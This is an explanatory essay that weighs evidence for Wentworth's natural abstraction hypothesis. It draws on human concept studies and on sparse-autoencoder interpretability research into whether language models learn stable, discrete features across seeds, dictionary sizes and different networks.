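This defence is reasonable, but it has a drawback. If an abstraction is a summary, the general properties of finches are presumably part of it, so people who disagree about those properties have different summaries, or at best different estimates of the same one. Two minds could then share a concept and still reach different conclusions when they used it.

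Marti and colleagues also asked people what percentage of others would give the same answer. People typically guessed about two thirds, even when almost nobody agreed with them. They guessed higher only on questions where nearly everyone did agree. So the feeling that other people mean the same thing by "snow" is poor evidence that they do.

In 1973, the linguist William Labov compared people's concepts more directly by asking them to name cups and bowls of graded heights and widths. The boundary between "cup" and "bowl" varied from person to person, and people disagreed more about unusual vessels than typical ones. This fits Wentworth's view that minds agree about the middle of a cluster and differ slightly at its edges. It does not show that a gap separates the two concepts, because a potter can make a vessel of any width in between. But most kitchens contain few such vessels, so someone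 who asks for a cup will usually get one, even from a person whose boundary is slightly different.

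## What concepts inside neural networks show

Experimenters have to infer people's concepts from their words and choices, but they can read every number inside a neural network while it runs. They can also retrain the network from a different starting point and compare the results. This lets them examine concepts without relying on definitions, which Wentworth considers imperfect stand-ins for concepts.

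If natural concepts have gaps between them and networks use these concepts, separate training runs on similar data should produce the same separate concepts. A finer search inside one network should also find new concepts without changing the ones already found. If concepts formed a continuum, each training run could divide it in different places, and each finer search could move the boundaries.

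### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at every stage of its processing. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers for each word or piece of a word. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can rarely read concepts off the list directly. Many of them assume instead that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and that the network adds up the directions of the concepts that apply:

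activation ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here each a is a direction and each z is the strength of one concept. For any text, nearly all the strengths are zero. A headline about a Wimbledon final might combine directions for tennis, England and championship matches, but not the many thousands of others.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to find these directions. Its encoder converts an activation into m strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the corresponding directions, weighted by their strengths. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activation while keeping most strengths at zero. To keep them at zero, some autoencoders penalize the strengths, while the "TopK" type keeps only the k largest. Each direction with its strength is a feature, and m is the dictionary size. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it and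 describe what they have in common.

Training rewards only short, accurate descriptions of activations, without reference to human concepts or natural latents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two real features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The speed and temperature of a gear are an example, because every gear has both.

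To compare two features, researchers usually calculate the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Most of the studies below count a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two random directions would rarely match by this standard, because in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions they are almost always close to right angles.

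### The same network with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order. They differed only in the seed, which determines the random numbers an autoencoder starts training from. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They called a feature shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared 30%.

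They then compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer. About 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight, for a total of roughly 100,000 features that only one autoencoder found. The share of such features fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If natural concepts form a small fixed set, a list of the concepts that different minds use should stop growing, but this list of features was still growing.

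However, all nine autoencoders were trained on the same network, so whatever concepts Pythia had were the same each time and the differences came from the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose explain that autoencoder training has many local optima, solutions that no small change improves, and the seed affects which one it reaches. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide the activations, not as a list of what the model uses. Their result is strong evidence against equating these features with natural concepts, but much weaker evidence about whether natural concepts exist.

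Agreement also depends on the type of autoencoder, and was higher with a penalty on feature strengths than with TopK. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used this penalty and smaller dictionaries, found that over 90% of features were shared. In the Pythia experiments, agreement fell with larger dictionaries or when more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training.

Training on more data also makes the features of sparse autoencoders more consistent. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Only 2% of the features in an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens had strict matches in the reference, compared with 29% for one trained on 50 million. Yet even the one trained on 5 million preserved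 the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, so autoencoders with very different features can do nearly the same job.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, autoencoders trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features. One condition is that all the best solutions contain the same features and are clearly separated from the alternatives. The proof assumes something close to the gap that Wentworth's critics doubt, so it cannot be evidence that the gap exists.

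The features that fail to reappear may not matter much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

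Removing some stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features often responded to rare surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings. This supports the defenders of natural abstractions, who would expect separate runs to find the same important concepts and differ in the trivial ones.

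The individual directions of unstable features changed from run to run, but together these features occupied much the same part of the activation space, which the matching test could not show. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in a space of 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in many different directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features they found for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

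All 100 features were real and distinct, so an autoencoder can fail to separate features even when they are distinct. It would presumably also produce different results each time if the plane contained a continuum, so we cannot tell from instability alone whether there are distinct features to find. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have found one possible cause of instability and have not shown that it explains every unstable feature.

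They also repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 network with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, so stability reflects something the trained network learned. But automatically generated descriptions of the random network's features could still score highly. A sensible-sounding description is therefore weak evidence that a network has the concept.

### Larger dictionaries

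In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that some features split when the dictionary was larger. One feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. This is a problem for Wentworth because the broad concept can disappear when the dictionary includes finer ones. He accepts the finer concepts themselves, such as seventeen kinds of snow.

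In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether any autoencoder's dictionary of features was canonical, meaning that its features were unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They used eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

Their first method was to insert features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If this made the rebuilt activations more accurate, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768, and inserting features like these tended to improve accuracy. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". So far this fits the prediction that a finer search reveals new concepts.

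Other features in the larger dictionaries represented the same information as the old ones but divided it differently, and some resembled several old features at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and needs only one. Since dictionaries are trained to use few features at a time, training favours the nine combinations even if the network stores colour and shape separately. The two dictionaries would then have different features for the same concepts in the network.

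Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features, to test whether these were combinations of something simpler. This autoencoder had a dictionary of 2,304 items, with about four active for each feature. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into items for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

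The Einstein example is evidence against indivisible features, but Wentworth's hypothesis does not require concepts to be indivisible. "Einstein" and "scientist" can share information and still be distinct, as "snow" and "wet snow" are. The breakdown was also incomplete, since its components accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the features' directions. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

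Feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues identified in 2024, is a related fault. An autoencoder may have one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active when "lion" appears, but training favours using only one. The "lion" feature can absorb the direction for the letter L, leaving the general feature inactive. The general feature then appears to have an arbitrary exception, although the network may represent the first letter of "lion" in the same way as that of any other word.

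In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that splitting and absorption are signs that an autoencoder has room for too few features. Suppose a network has features for pets, dogs and cats. An autoencoder with room for only one feature will learn a rough version of "pet". With room for two, it does best by learning "pet and dog" and "pet and cat". With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat". The general "pet" feature should therefore disappear as the autoencoder grows, then return when there is enough room.

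They found this pattern for the letter A in gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that converts a whole text into one list of numbers. The table shows how often the broad "starts with A" feature was active on words beginning with each of three letter pairs.

| Dictionary size | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

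The largest dictionary could also use 128 features at a time, while the other two could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from the limit on active features. This supports the view that the tool causes the problem, but it also means the list of features depends on a setting whose correct value nobody knows.

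### Why one dictionary might be correct

The theorems on natural latents don't specify how to divide information into separate concepts. Peng and colleagues offer an answer for concepts that are absent from most inputs. They assume that a network builds each activation exactly from at most K of M features, and that inputs exist for every combination of K features at varied strengths. They also assume the features' directions differ enough for the strengths to be recoverable.

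Under these conditions, they prove that no other dictionary of the same size can describe every activation with K features at a time, and that no dictionary of any size can do so with fewer than K. A smaller dictionary needs at least 2K features for some inputs. They call the original features atomic.

They illustrate the idea with someone who looks out every day at a tree beside a pavement. A single word for "tree beside a pavement" would save that person effort. But to describe a tree in a field, the person would need that word plus another for "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better once each also appears without the other.

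Unlike redundancy and the uniqueness of natural latents, this gives a reason to prefer some concepts to their mixtures. It doesn't favor a gear's speed and temperature over mixtures of the two, because both are always present and a description needs two numbers either way. The theorem also assumes that an exact list of atomic features exists, so it cannot show that real networks have one.

Peng and colleagues therefore tested other predictions of the claim that atomic features exist. If they do, the paper argues, larger dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common, and should keep the ones that smaller dictionaries found. The mathematical guarantee of how many features a dictionary will recover is fairly weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, so quadrupling the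 dictionary only about doubles it. In simulations, the autoencoders did much better than the guarantee.

They trained autoencoders on 90 million texts for gemini-embedding-2 and for llama-embed-nemotron-8b, a similar model from Nvidia. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, 73% of the features for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement, but the figures are not directly comparable because the models differ, the dictionary of 4,096 contains mostly common features, and Paulo and Belrose required both encoder and decoder directions to match.

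Peng and colleagues also trained autoencoders on five different selections of text, including one based on Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of features matched from one selection to another. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. At most 15% of these directions matched, and typically only about 1% did. Similar data alone therefore do not explain the agreement. But the autoencoders for each model were all applied to the same trained network, so these results provide little evidence about whether separate networks learn the same concepts.

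### Concepts that form circles

Some concepts inside networks have a continuous shape. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a sparse autoencoder can represent such a shape. A small group of features can describe the whole shape together, as two coordinates describe any point on a plane, or many features can each cover one small piece.

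When an autoencoder splits a continuum into tiles, the usual matching test can make the features look perfectly stable even though the continuum has no natural divisions. Suppose a network represents every hue as a point on a circle with no gaps, and an autoencoder divides the circle into six equal tiles. A second run might do the same but start 30 degrees further round, so that every boundary moves. The nearest centres would then be 30 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.87, and the test would count all six features as shared. A larger dictionary with twelve equal tiles would have a centre within 15 degrees of each original one, so all six features would also appear to persist.

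A better test is whether two features are active on the same inputs. If each hue feature is on inside its tile and off outside it, the nearest tiles in the two shifted sets of six have a correlation of 0.4. Between the six tiles and the twelve, the correlation is at most about 0.67, so both figures are below the 0.7 that Peng and colleagues require. When they used this test, 60% of the Gemini features and 66% of the Nemotron features still persisted. Tiling therefore cannot easily explain most of their result, though 0.67 is close enough to the threshold to leave some doubt.

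Wentworth could reply that the whole circle is one natural abstraction with a continuous range of values, like temperature, so it doesn't matter that different seeds produce different tiles. Gerasimov and colleagues' findings partly support this reply, because the part of the space that unstable features occupy reappeared from run to run.

But if the natural units are whole circles and planes, a list of features does not identify them. Researchers would need another way to tell where one unit ends and the next begins. Even if the same plane reappears, that does not tell us whether it contains two separate concepts, such as speed and temperature, or a single concept that needs two numbers, such as a position on a map.

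Peng and colleagues respond that continuous shapes are compatible with atomic features. They found small sets of features that together trace shapes for dates and colours, and they argue that such shapes can arise just because certain features tend to be active together. This shows that a curve in the activations need not be a single indivisible concept. However, an autoencoder could also produce such a set of features by dividing a real continuum into segments.

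### Agreement between networks

Comparing separate networks bears more directly on the natural abstraction hypothesis. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues reported that several image-recognition networks had developed similar detectors for edges and curves, though they called their evidence anecdotal. Edge detectors are a nearly optimal way to encode small patches of an image, so almost any good network might be expected to develop them. Their similarity doesn't show that networks also have similar detectors for dogs or trees. Researchers are also more likely to notice features that look alike than features with no counterpart.

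In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks with different tasks and kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". As evidence, they compared which inputs each network represents as similar. For example, if one network places a picture of a cat near a picture of a dog, another might place the words "cat" and "dog" near each other. They reported that these similarities matched more closely between more capable networks.

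Wentworth and Lorell cite this work, along with the success of methods that merge parts of different networks, as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common representations. Later studies tested the idea by translating between networks. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a system to convert one text model's representations into another's without showing it any matched pairs of texts. This could work only if the two models' representations had a similar overall structure.

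*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps several language models into one shared space and trains a single sparse autoencoder there, with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. When two models received the same text, they shared on average about 24 of their 32 active features, whereas two random selections would almost never share any. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, whose activations were not in the autoencoder's training data. One shared feature responded to numbers and another to nationalities.

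This is good evidence that the models contain much of the same information in a similar arrangement, but it isn't evidence that they divide it in the same places, because the autoencoder supplied one set of divisions for all of them. If you line up two maps of a country, any grid you draw on one will fit the other, even if the grid is unrelated to the country's borders.

Comparisons of overall geometry have the same limitation. They measure how alike two spaces are, but discreteness depends on whether there are gaps within each space. Suppose two networks each place 360 hues evenly around a circle, and one circle is a rotated copy of the other. The distance between any two hues is the same in both networks, so the match is perfect, even though neither network has any natural division between hues. The match would also be perfect if both networks instead grouped the hues into the same six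 tight clumps.

Geometry also cannot distinguish separate concepts from their mixtures. Suppose one network stores a gear's speed s and temperature t as the pair (s, t), and another stores the mixtures

(s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2

In the first network, a gear with speed 3 and temperature 1, in suitable units, is √5 away from a gear with speed 1 and temperature 2. The distance is the same in the second network, because the mixtures only reflect the plane across a line, which preserves all distances. Comparing distances therefore cannot distinguish the two networks. So the convergence that Huh and colleagues describe supports claim 1a, that minds draw on the same body of information, much more than claim 1b, that the abstractions are discrete.

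To compare the divisions themselves, researchers have to train a separate autoencoder on each network. Peng and colleagues did this with Gemini and Nemotron and looked for features that were active on the same texts. Of the about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, roughly 11,000 matched with a correlation of at least 0.7. Some were specific, such as mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and plants of the milkvetch family. The two companies' models thus had thousands of narrow topics in common, but over 90% of the features had no match at this level.

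Two autoencoders trained on the same network with different random seeds can differ greatly. Seeds alone could therefore explain many of the missing matches, and the figure of 11,000 may underestimate how much the models share. But both models learned from text that people wrote, and people already have words for bearings and tariffs, so the models may have learned these categories from human language rather than from the structure of the world.

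### What a direct test would need

Among these studies, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* comes closest to a direct test of discreteness. It examines whether features persist when researchers change the dictionary, the data or the model, but it does not check for gaps between neighbouring concepts.

Some of the results offer indirect evidence about gaps between concepts. When Paulo and Belrose plotted the similarity of features paired across two autoencoders, the pairs fell into two groups, one with high similarity and one with low. If features could vary smoothly from run to run, one might expect more pairs in between. But many low-similarity pairs contain a feature that the other autoencoder did not find, so the two groups may only reflect which features reappeared and which did not.

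The comparison of Gemini and Nemotron is less favourable to the hypothesis. If each feature in one model had either a true counterpart in the other or nothing like it, a slightly looser standard should add few matches. But when Peng and colleagues lowered the required correlation from 0.7 to 0.5, the number of matches rose from about 11,000 to 27,000. Noise could explain some of the weaker matches, since it lowers the correlation even between true counterparts, but concepts that differ by degrees could also produce them.

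Wentworth had anticipated this kind of difficulty. In 2022 he ran some fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, but he designed them around information at a distance rather than separate concepts. The next year he wrote that the details he still had to work out were the ones where it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing.

A direct test could start with artificial networks whose concepts the researchers already know, some with separate concepts and others with a true continuum. The method would have to tell the two kinds apart before anyone relied on its results for a language model. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data that would suit the first kind, since all the features were distinct, but their data did not include a continuum for comparison.

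Researchers could test whether two neighbouring features in a real network are separate concepts by replacing one with a series of mixtures that gradually approach the other. If the concepts are separate, the mixtures should describe the network's activations clearly worse than either original does, and the same should hold in networks trained on very different data. If every mixture works almost as well as the originals, there is no gap between the two concepts, even if an autoencoder reliably finds the originals.
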